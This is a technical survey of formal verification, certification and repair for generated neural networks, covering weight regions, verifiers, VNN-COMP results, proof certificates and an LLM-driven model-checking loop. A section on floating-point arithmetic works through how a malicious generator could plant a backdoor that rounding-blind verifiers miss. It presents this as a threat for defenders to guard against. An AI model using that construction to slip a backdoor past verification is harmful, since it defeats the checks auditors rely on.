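In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) want to show that removing any one person from the training data would not change a network's answers near a given input. Checking this directly would mean training a separate network for each person, often more than 10,000. Instead, they train about 7% of these networks and use the spread of each weight to predict an interval for it. Together, the intervals form a box that contains an unseen network with a probability of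 at least 0.9, and a verifier then analyses the box. Wide intervals make the proof harder, so they group similar networks and give each group a smaller box.

To apply this idea to a weight generator, an auditor could sample some networks, fit a box around their weights, and try to verify the whole box. This does not alter the generator's outputs. If the proof succeeds, it covers any later output that falls inside the box. The auditor can easily detect outputs that fall outside and examine them separately.

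### Projection based on sampling

Weight regions can also be based on tests instead of proofs. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao and Borrelli, 2025) introduces SCPO, a method that tries several small weight changes and measures a safety score g for each, where zero or less is safe. It then combines these changes into an update that stays as close as possible to the proposed training update while keeping an estimated upper limit on g at or below zero. The size of this calculation depends on the number of trials and scores, not the number of weights, so the method suits large networks.

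The estimate assumes that g is smooth, meaning that for a small change Δ, g differs from a straight-line prediction by at most (L/2)‖Δ‖². If L is too low, the method can approve an unsafe update. Suppose g = −1 + 4Δ² for a single weight. The true L is then 8, and changes up to 0.5 are safe. With an estimate of L = 2, the method would allow a change of 1, where g is 3. Cao and Borrelli estimate L from the steepest change observed so far. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, and they increase L whenever a measurement contradicts it.

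SCPO's proof that every update is safe also requires a safe starting network, which is obtained by adding a network that initially outputs zero to a trusted backup controller. In the control experiment, however, g is the worst result over a 50×50 grid of states. Such a maximum generally has kinks where one state replaces another as the worst, so it may not satisfy the proof's smoothness assumption. The grid points are also about 0.6 units apart, and the proof does not cover the states between them. In tests, the learned controller remained stable wherever the backup was stable, but this was not proved. SCPO moves in small steps from a safe network, whereas a weight generator may produce a completely different one.

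### Regions for hypernetworks and diffusion models

At least one system, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), already combines weight regions with a hypernetwork in the usual sense. It gives each task a small box of embeddings instead of a single embedding. The hypernetwork turns this box into a box of weights, and the target network turns that into a range of outputs for each example. Training penalises the worst case in the range. Working with embedding boxes is easier than adjusting millions of weight limits directly, as the earlier method InterContiNet did. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, HINT averaged 79.2% accuracy against InterContiNet's 42.0% when the network was given the task's identity.

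The method aims to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, but its guarantee against forgetting is weak. Each new task changes the hypernetwork, and only a penalty discourages changes to the weights it generates for earlier tasks. The theorem assumes that, after the last task, every embedding in each task's box still gives correct outputs for that task. Under that assumption, any embedding shared by all the boxes gives correct outputs for every task. The assumption is hard to satisfy, and Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee lasts only while the penalty remains effective. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the method "not strictly sound" for this reason. A single network built from a shared embedding also reached only about 15% on CIFAR-100.

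Freezing the hypernetwork would remove this weakness. Suppose a frozen hypernetwork sets both output weights of the running example to 1 + 0.1c, where the descriptor c is between −0.5 and 0.5. Both weights then lie between 0.95 and 1.05, inside the certified region, so every network the hypernetwork can generate meets the requirement.

For a diffusion model, the developer could project each finished sample onto the region. It would probably be better to build the limits into the generator, for example by setting each weight to its central value plus its half-width times tanh(u), where u can be any real number. The generator could then learn to work within the region, instead of having the weights it generates changed afterward.

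These applications are inferences from the mathematics, and they face several obstacles. One is that reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the function. In the running example, swapping the units moves one weight from −1 to 1, far outside any region certified here. Software should therefore match the units to those of the central network before projecting.

Good networks may still be far apart after reordering, which is the larger problem. Projecting a distant network onto a small box produces something close to the box's centre, which is safe but no longer does what the user asked. A developer could certify a box around each of many good networks and use the nearest box. This might suit generators that mostly copy their training networks, but someone would have to measure whether the copies fall inside the boxes. Regions look more promising when all the outputs are variants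 of one network and must meet the same requirement.

Depth makes the boxes smaller. If the hidden weights and biases of the running example may also vary by d, the split bound becomes

y ≤ (1 + d)(1.5 + 5.5d),

which certifies only d ≤ 0.014 instead of 0.067. Part of this loss is real, since the exact limit also falls, from 0.6 to 0.08. In deeper networks, the ranges widen at each layer and changes to early layers affect everything after them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers may end up effectively frozen. Generators that output only a small classifier on top of a fixed network, as Text2Weight does, avoid much of this difficulty. But Text2Weight's networks recognise different classes, so one accuracy requirement would not fit them all.

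Finally, every region needs a central network that already meets the requirement. SafeAdapt returns no region if the first network fails its test, and Anisimov and colleagues gave their networks extra safety training so that they would pass. A generator's developer would also have to find at least one network and prove that it meets the requirement before certifying any others around it.

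## Proving a property of one finished network

A verifier takes a network's weights and a specification, and tries to prove that no permitted input violates the specification. It may instead find an input that does, which it returns as a counterexample, or run out of time. The check does not depend on how the weights were produced, so it is the same for generated and trained networks. A developer can use a verifier to verify the central network of a certified region, or to check generated networks that fall outside every region.

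### Proving the running example

The running example computes h1 = relu(x1 − x2), h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 + h2. The requirement is that y ≤ 1.6 for all inputs between 0 and 1. With plain ranges, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 both lie between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit is at most 1 and y is at most 2. Because this bound is above 1.6, it doesn't settle whether the requirement holds.

The split at x2 = 0.5 in the previous section is a small example of branch and bound, a method that divides the inputs into parts and computes new bounds for each part. When both output weights are 1, that one split is enough.

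| Inputs | h1 at most | h2 at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x2 ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every permitted input belongs to at least one of the two parts, so the requirement holds for all of them.

Suppose the requirement were y ≤ 0.9. Many verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, for example by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that raises y. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1, so the requirement is false. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once. More splitting could never have proved the requirement, because the upper bound on y is always at least 1 in the part that contains this input.

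### Using lines instead of ranges

Stronger verifiers keep track of how h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the running example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so the lines give h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and leaves y ≤ x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. The verifier therefore proves the requirement without any split.

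A stricter requirement, such as y ≤ 1.2, still needs splits. It is usually better to split on the state of a ReLU unit than on an input when the network has many inputs. A unit is active if its input is at least 0, so that it passes the input on unchanged, and inactive if it outputs 0. The search goes like this:

1. With no split, y is at most 1.5, which is inconclusive.
2. If the first unit is inactive, y = h2, which is at most 1.
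3. If the first unit is active, y is at most 1.5x1 − 0.5x2. This can still reach 1.5, so the verifier splits on the second unit.
4. If both units are active, y = 2x1 − 1, which is at most 1.
5. If only the first is active, y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.

These five calculations form a tree, and the three conclusive ones (steps 2, 4 and 5) are its leaves. Together, the leaves cover every case and prove that y never exceeds 1.

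α,β-CROWN works in roughly this way, with many branches running at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It also adjusts its bounding lines by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible. It won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

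### Giving the problem to a solver

Another approach is to write the network as a set of constraints and use a solver to search for an input that breaks the requirement. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that separates the linear equations, such as y = h1 + h2, from the ReLU constraints.

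The basic procedure first solves the linear part alone. If that has no solution, no counterexample exists. If the solution also satisfies the ReLU constraints, it is a real counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a ReLU unit, treats its active and inactive states as two separate problems, and repeats the procedure on each. For y > 1.2 in the running example, the first solution might be x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.5. The second unit should output 0 for this input, not 0.5, so the solver has to split.

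Marabou recomputes bounds each time it reaches a new case, because tighter bounds may show that some units can have only one state. It also represents each split as a change to existing bounds instead of adding equations. Wu and colleagues report that this more than halved the running time of its linear solver.

A mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can express both states at once. For a unit h = relu(z) with z between −1 and 1, it adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and requires

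h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ d and h ≤ z + 1 − d.

These conditions force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. If the solver temporarily lets d be a fraction, the highest possible h is (z + 1)/2, the same line as before. Solvers get a bound from this easier problem and then split into the cases d = 0 and d = 1, so the three approaches have much in common.

### Why some proofs take so long

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, even for simple networks. This is because a logic puzzle can be turned into a network. Suppose each unknown in the puzzle is 0 or 1, and one condition is "a or b or not c". The unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the values break this condition and 0 if they satisfy it. Verifiers also allow inputs between 0 and 1, but relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. If one output adds up the broken conditions and another adds up this second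 expression over all the unknowns, any input that makes both outputs 0 solves the puzzle.

A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly, which is possible only if P = NP. Even so, the 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 unknowns, and four verifiers solved all of them.

### What current verifiers can prove

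*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the 2026 main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Total queries |
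|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 200 |
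| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but settled only 62% of those about transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the architecture and the range of inputs, and some of the VGGNet16 queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also exclude queries that simple linear bounds can prove, so the success rate on typical queries would be higher.

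Most of the image queries concern robustness around one chosen picture, and a proof for that picture does not establish robustness around any other. Verifiers can now also check some properties that relate several runs of a network, such as monotonicity. Four tools found a violation in every one of 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks.

The network sizes in these results are encouraging for weight generators. Text2Weight's classifiers are smaller than most of the networks in the table, and DeepWeightFlow's largest networks are somewhat smaller than VGGNet16. Text2Weight's classifiers receive features from a frozen image network. A verifier could easily prove that such a classifier gives the same answer for a small range of features, but to prove this for a range of pixels, it would have to analyse the image network too.

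Proofs about the competition's sentence classifiers have a similar limitation. Each query covers a box drawn around several rewordings of one sentence in the space of numerical sentence embeddings. The proof covers every point in the box, but another rewording with the same meaning may fall outside it.

### Transformers

Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the input. Suppose both lie between 0 and 1. Then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k are valid linear bounds, but either can be loose. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, but the bounds give 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Taking the smaller of the two gives a better bound, but that bound is not linear.

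In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) solve this problem by writing the smaller bound with a ReLU, since the minimum of q and k is q − relu(q − k). This lets them use existing methods for bounding ReLUs. They tested 10 sentiment classifiers, including versions of TinyBERT, on 140 tasks each. Their bounds were tighter than those of the leading earlier method on most tasks, but took longer to compute. They describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

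The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, against 123 for α,β-CROWN, but this is weak evidence that ACT is better, because the benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples. A tool that wrongly reported a proof would therefore probably not lose points. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect results on other benchmarks.

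For language models, current proofs cover only small internal steps. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for 85.4% of 480 attention queries in the first layer of GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, under very small changes to the layer's input. Interval bounds certified 8.5%. However, a search for damaging changes left only 44.8% of the queries stable. A sound method cannot certify more queries than remain stable under such a search, so the 85.4% and 44.8% figures can both be right only if they measure different properties. A certificate for one attention step also does not cover the text the model then generates. Nobody can yet use these methods to prove that a generated adapter leaves a large language model's refusals unchanged.

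### Aircraft controllers under uncertainty

A verifier can also help to bound the probability of an accident. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, studied networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They combined a verifier with a model of how the aircraft respond, which includes random variation. Their method has three steps:

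1. Treat the whole range of situations as one cell, and ask the verifier which actions the network could choose somewhere in that cell.
2. If there is more than one, split the cell, and continue until each cell has a single action or is too small to split.
3. For each cell, compute the probability of an accident, assuming the worst action that the verifier could not rule out and the worst cell that each outcome could lead to.

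Katz and colleagues explain the method with a robot on a slippery floor that contains a pit. The robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Suppose the pit is below its cell, and that the risk of falling in later is 0.02 from the cell above and 0.05 from the cells on either side. Going up then has a risk of

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.124,

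while going right has a risk of 0.142. If the network might choose either action in this cell, the method uses 0.142.

The result is an upper limit on the risk, as long as the model of motion is correct. The true risk may be much lower, especially if the cells are large. Smaller cells give a tighter limit but require more calls to the verifier. To reduce the number of calls, Katz and colleagues first run the network at the corners of each cell. If it outputs different actions at different corners, the cell needs splitting and no call is needed.

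### Wrong verdicts and proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier's report that none exists usually comes with no evidence. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) points out that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, and that researchers have repeatedly found bugs that make the tools report false properties as proved.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. One unfinished tool had 955 penalties, largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The other five tools had none, which is reassuring but does not prove that they are sound. One of these five, Vibecheck, came second, and its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

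A proof certificate lets others check the result without trusting the verifier. For y ≤ 1.6 in the running example, the certificate can consist of three inequalities, each with the multiplier 1:

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2
x1 ≤ 1

Adding them and cancelling x1 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5, which contradicts y > 1.6. A checker only has to confirm that the first two lines are valid bounds for the ReLUs and then do the addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. If the verifier had to split, the certificate is a tree with a list of multipliers for each leaf, and the checker also confirms that the splits cover every case.

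Certificates can be extremely large, partly because verifiers record many intermediate facts that the proof never uses. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which facts each leaf depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to verification time. The extra verification time is worthwhile if several people will check the same certificate.

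The checker needs to be trustworthy too. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect both the verifier and the checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker written in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it the first certified checker for neural network verification. This approach works only because the checker is much simpler than the verifier. The 2025 paper argues that proving a full verifier correct would be close to infeasible.

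The competition does not yet require certificates, although its organisers hope to require them eventually. Marabou's certificates, as Wu and colleagues described them in 2024, did not work with some of its features, including parallel solving. An auditor who can't get a certificate should run a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first. For example, α,β-CROWN and a simpler tool called SuperSimple use the same library to compute bounds, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

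### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A malicious generator could exploit the rounding that most verifiers ignore. Suppose a network computes

a = relu(x + 16,777,216)

and later adds x − a + 16,777,216 to its output. For any x between 0 and 2 this sum is exactly 0 in real arithmetic, so a proof that ignores rounding would treat it as harmless. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216. With x = 1, a computer that adds the terms from left to right gets 1 instead of 0. Multiplying the sum by a large weight would turn it into a backdoor.

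The order of addition also matters. If the computer adds x and 16,777,216 before subtracting a, it gets 0 and the backdoor disappears. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have built networks with backdoors that verifiers can't detect if they ignore numerical precision. They also explain that ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not fix the order of operations, and that the software may choose different algorithms on different machines. Converting the original network to ONNX can also introduce errors.

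The competition's organisers faced a milder form of this problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted range, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for disproving it. In 2026 they ran each counterexample in a fixed version of the software and required the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its result couldn't overturn another tool's proof.

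Some tools account for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU. Networks that use only integers avoid part of the rounding problem, but verifiers need different methods for them. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks inside the theorem prover Lean and checks certificates produced by other tools against that definition, so the proof and the program refer to the same network. The proof does not cover the fast code that runs on a GPU. An auditor should also reject generated networks with unnecessarily huge weights.

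### Checking thousands of networks

For small networks, loading the verifier can take longer than the proof. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 ACAS Xu queries, plus about 7.5 seconds to start. If a generator made a network every five seconds, PyRAT could check one requirement per network on one machine, but only if it stayed loaded between queries. The competition's organisers are considering a batch mode for future years.

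Trying a fast method first also makes sense. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries line bounds once without splitting. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries (46%), which would have left only the rest for a more powerful verifier. But SuperSimple also received 14 penalties, and a fast first check must be as sound as the slower one if its proofs are to be accepted.

When a new network resembles one that a verifier has already checked, incremental verification can reuse parts of the old proof. Suppose both output weights of the running example change from 1 to 1.1 and the requirement is y ≤ 1.2. A new search would repeat the five calculations in the earlier tree. Starting from the tree's three leaves takes only three calculations, or 40% fewer. Each leaf gives a limit of 1.1, which proves the requirement. The proof is still sound because the verifier recomputes every bound with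 the new weights. If a leaf is inconclusive, the search continues from that leaf.

Reusing the leaves in this way can save at most about half of the bound calculations, because a tree with n leaves has n − 1 other nodes. Larger savings require a better tree, for example one that leaves out splits that barely helped. Sometimes a single calculation is enough. If the output weights are 1.05 and 0.98 and the requirement is y ≤ 1.6, the certificate's two line bounds give

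y ≤ 1.015x1 − 0.035x2 + 0.525 ≤ 1.54,

so no search is necessary. Reuse should suit generators that produce variants of one network. It will help less when a language model designs a new network for each request, or when similar networks have their units in different orders.

Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. If z always lies between 1 and 5, relu(z) equals z, and a verifier doesn't need to split it into cases. The expression relu(z − 3) − relu(3 − z) + 3 also equals z but has two units that may need splitting. The competition includes a benchmark that makes networks harder to verify in a similar way. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 of its queries, but PyRAT settled only 94.

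Developers can instead train networks to be easy to verify, but verification can still be slow. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with such a method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out. For the worst network, 14% timed out, and those 1,433 queries alone would take one machine more than 16 days. A system that checks networks as it generates them needs a much shorter limit, and it should treat a network as unproved if the check exceeds that limit.

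## Generating, checking and repairing in a loop

When a network fails a check, the developer can generate a new network or use the result of the check to repair the failed one. Gross's system is a complete loop of this kind, in which a language model writes a policy and a model checker tests it.

### Computing a policy's chance of success

Gross describes each environment as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. A policy picks one action in every state. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so a model checker can compute the probability of an outcome. Gross writes the outcomes in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the notation used in the earlier requirement P≥0.99(¬collision U goal).

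Suppose a robot can drive fast or slowly. At each step, driving fast takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and into an obstacle with probability 0.02, and otherwise leaves it where it was. If p is the probability of reaching the goal without a collision, then p = 0.9 + 0.08p, so p = 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978. For driving slowly, the corresponding probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, which give p = 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998, so only the slow policy meets the requirement.

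Gross's software runs the network in every state that the policy can reach. The model checker Storm then solves the resulting equations together, which gives the probability up to a small numerical error. Simulating many runs would only estimate it.

### The pipeline

1. **Writing.** The language model receives the source code of the environment, the requirement, a description in words and the shape of the network. It returns every weight, along with notes and a list of states with the action it intends in each.
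2. **Self-check.** Software rejects weights with the wrong shape and runs the network on the listed states. After a failure, the language model gets up to two more attempts. If none passes, the pipeline accepts the last answer that at least had the right format.
3. **Dataset repair (optional).** Storm computes the optimal actions in every state. The language model sees up to 200 states in which the network chose another action, and edits the weights. After at most five rounds, the pipeline keeps the most accurate network.
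4. **Model checking.** Storm computes the probability of meeting the requirement. If it is too low, the language model receives the result, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated episode, and edits the weights again. It has to work out for itself which decisions caused the failure. After at most five rounds, the pipeline returns the best network that Storm has checked.

Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with three runs each in three environments.

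| Environment | Task | States | Weights | Best possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 17 | 100 | 0.822 |
| Transporter | Complete two taxi jobs without running out of fuel | 8,560 | 1,606 | 1 |
| Stock Market | Turn a capital of 5 into 50 | 14,551 | 1,347 | 1 |

In all 18 runs, the first network reached the best possible probability, so the language models never needed Storm's feedback. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks did so even though they chose an optimal action in only 39% of states. Their suboptimal actions in the other states did not affect the outcome from the starting position.

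Gross then set a stricter requirement for the taxi:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2).

The taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, must never carry a passenger when it has less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that meets this requirement, and in five of them the first network already met it.

In one of those five, dataset repair raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored it to 1. The pipeline runs the model checker only after dataset repair, so it had discarded a network that already passed. It would be better to check first and keep any network that passes.

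In principle, even 100% accuracy would not be enough. An action counts as optimal if the taxi can still achieve the best possible probability afterward. A taxi that keeps leaving the petrol station and coming back could therefore choose an optimal action at every step and never finish a job.

When Gross added a third job, four of the six networks completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two failed. The two-job and three-job environments behave identically until the taxi finishes its second job, so the failures come from states after that point, which the original requirement did not cover.

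Writing the numbers was harder for the language models than choosing a policy. DeepSeek returned weights of the wrong shape in 32 of 67 answers, and Kimi in 8 of 28. Nearly all of these answers had a matrix with 30, 31, 33 or 34 rows instead of 32, which suggests that the models miscounted the rows. Software can easily catch such errors. Another 15 answers failed the self-check, and the pipeline accepted six of them after the retries ran out.

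### What the loop guarantees

Storm checks every network before the pipeline returns it, and the user receives the computed probability. If no attempt meets the requirement within the permitted rounds, the pipeline returns the best failed attempt, clearly labelled as a failure.

The language model designs its policy from the same environment source code that Storm uses, so a mistake in that code affects both. If the code has the wrong fuel consumption, the language model will design a policy for that consumption and Storm will verify the policy against the same wrong figure.

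When the network selects an unavailable action, Gross's software substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The computed probability applies to the network combined with this rule, so the deployed system needs the same rule.

The method is hard to scale because the language model has to write every weight as text and Storm has to handle every reachable state. The model already miscounts at 32 rows, and the number of states multiplies as the environment grows. A second, independent taxi could turn 8,560 states into 73 million. The method also covers only policies that depend on the current state alone and always choose the same action in that state.

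The experiments provide little evidence of how well the repair works, because 23 of the 24 initial networks already met their requirements. Gross also can't rule out that these environments were in the language models' training data.

### Computing the smallest repair

Provable repair replaces the language model's judgement with a calculation. Suppose the running example, y = h1 + h2, must now satisfy y ≤ 0.9. It fails at (1, 0), where y is 1. The lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1 divide the square of permitted inputs into four triangles. Within each triangle, each ReLU unit is either always active or always inactive, so y is linear and reaches its highest value at a corner.

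The triangles have five different corners. At three of them both hidden units are 0. At (1, 0) only h1 is positive, with a value of 1, and at (1, 1) only h2 is, also with a value of 1. If the output weights are v1 and v2, the requirement for infinitely many inputs becomes

v1 ≤ 0.9 and v2 ≤ 0.9.

The smallest repair of the output layer therefore lowers both weights from 1 to 0.9.

This works because changing an output weight does not move the triangles. If a hidden weight changed instead, so that h1 became relu(0.9x1 − x2), the line where h1 switches on would move from x1 = x2 to 0.9x1 = x2, and the triangles would move with it. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which units are active, and the repaired copy determines their values. The output then depends linearly on the changes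 to any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest change that works or prove that none exists for that layer.

The repaired network is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. In the example, h1 would switch on at x1 = x2 = 0.5 with a value of 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so its value would jump there instead of changing continuously. Both the verifier and the deployed software have to support this design.

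Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with 727,626 weights that had misclassified most of a set of 752 unusual photographs. After the best repair, which took about eight and a half minutes, it classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also corrected all the errors, but it took at least 82 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13.4 to 15.4 points. However, finding the best layer to repair required trying ten, which took over four hours when done one after another. Two of the ten layers provably had no repair.

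They also repaired an ACAS Xu network that violated a safety property over five inputs, which took 21.2 seconds. Since finding the linear regions was practical only in two dimensions, they repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space. The repaired network provably meets the property at every point on those slices, and it still gave correct answers on 5,466 sampled points that had been correct before. But the guarantee covered only the slices, and 290 of 5,466 known violations outside them remained, so the network still violates the original property.

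Later methods extend the guarantee. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) computes bounds over all inputs similar to each chosen example, then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that satisfies them. *WARP* (2026) repairs inner layers of transformers that classify text, whereas earlier provable methods for transformers changed only the last layer. Its guarantee covers only the texts used in the repair, so other texts still need testing.

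A repair can break something that used to work. The running example originally gave y = 0.5 at (0.5, 0), but the repaired version gives 0.45. Keeping that output at 0.5 requires v1 to be at least 1, which contradicts v1 ≤ 0.9. Solving the linear program would prove that no change to the output weights meets both requirements. The clamp from an earlier section, here 0.9 − relu(0.9 − y), meets both.

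Rounding can also undo a repair. If the deployed format stores weights in steps of 0.25, both repaired weights round from 0.9 back to 1 and the violation returns. Wurm shows that searching for a repair among a finite set of stored values is in a different complexity class from searching among all real numbers. A repair tool should therefore search only values the deployed format can store, or the developer should verify the network again after rounding.

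### Learning from counterexamples

Finding every linear region is often impractical. Counterexample-guided synthesis instead starts with a short list of inputs. The software proposes a network that is correct on those inputs, and a verifier searches for a violation elsewhere. If it finds one, the software adds that input to the list and tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain. Zavatteri and colleagues' method of retraining on corrected examples, described earlier, is one version of this approach.

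For the running example and y ≤ 0.9, the loop might go like this:

1. The verifier finds (1, 0), where y = 1. The smallest correction lowers v1 to 0.9.
2. The verifier finds (1, 1), where y is still 1. The software lowers v2 to 0.9.
3. The verifier proves that no violation remains.

A network that passes the loop's final check has the same guarantee as any other verified network, but the loop may never produce one. After step 1, every input with x1 = 1 and x2 above 0 is a violation. Suppose the verifier returns x2 = 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, halving the distance to 0.2 each time. The smallest correction is always to lower v1 a little further, so v2 stays at 1 and the loop never ends. A verifier that returned the worst violation would return (1, 1) immediately.

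Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that such loops end for some simpler kinds of model and show that in general they can run forever. They couldn't establish a guarantee for neural networks, although their experiments suggest that common verifiers work well enough in practice. A developer should limit the number of rounds, as Gross does, and treat reaching the limit as a failure.

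### When the environment changes

The same kind of loop can also learn the certificate itself. For a controlled machine, a barrier certificate is a function B of the machine's state that meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- B in the next state is at most λ times B in the current state, for some λ between 0 and 1.

If B starts at or below 0, the third condition keeps it there, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose a controller halves a cart's distance x from the centre at each step. The cart starts within 1 metre of the centre and must stay less than 3 metres away. The function B = |x| − 2 meets all three conditions with λ = 0.5. If somebody then places an obstacle between 0.4 and 0.6 metres from the centre, the certificate no longer holds, even though the controller hasn't changed, because B is negative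 there. A cart that starts at 1 metre will hit the obstacle on its first step.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle a new obstacle by drawing a box around it. Outside the box, they keep the old controller and certificate. Inside it, they first try to repair the certificate alone, then the certificate and controller together, and finally retrain both. A last check ensures that the machine remains safe when it enters or leaves the box.

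The method restored safety in every test, across four control tasks with five new obstacles each, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long on average when it succeeded. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. The proof requires the obstacle's position and an accurate model of how the machine moves.

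### How reliably language models repair networks

A language model can make repairs that a linear program cannot. The linear program needs a list of inputs with acceptable outputs and changes only one layer, so it can't easily correct a plan that goes wrong over a long sequence of actions. Gross's pipeline made that kind of correction for the taxi. But a linear program can prove that no repair of a given kind exists, which a language model's failure to find one does not prove.

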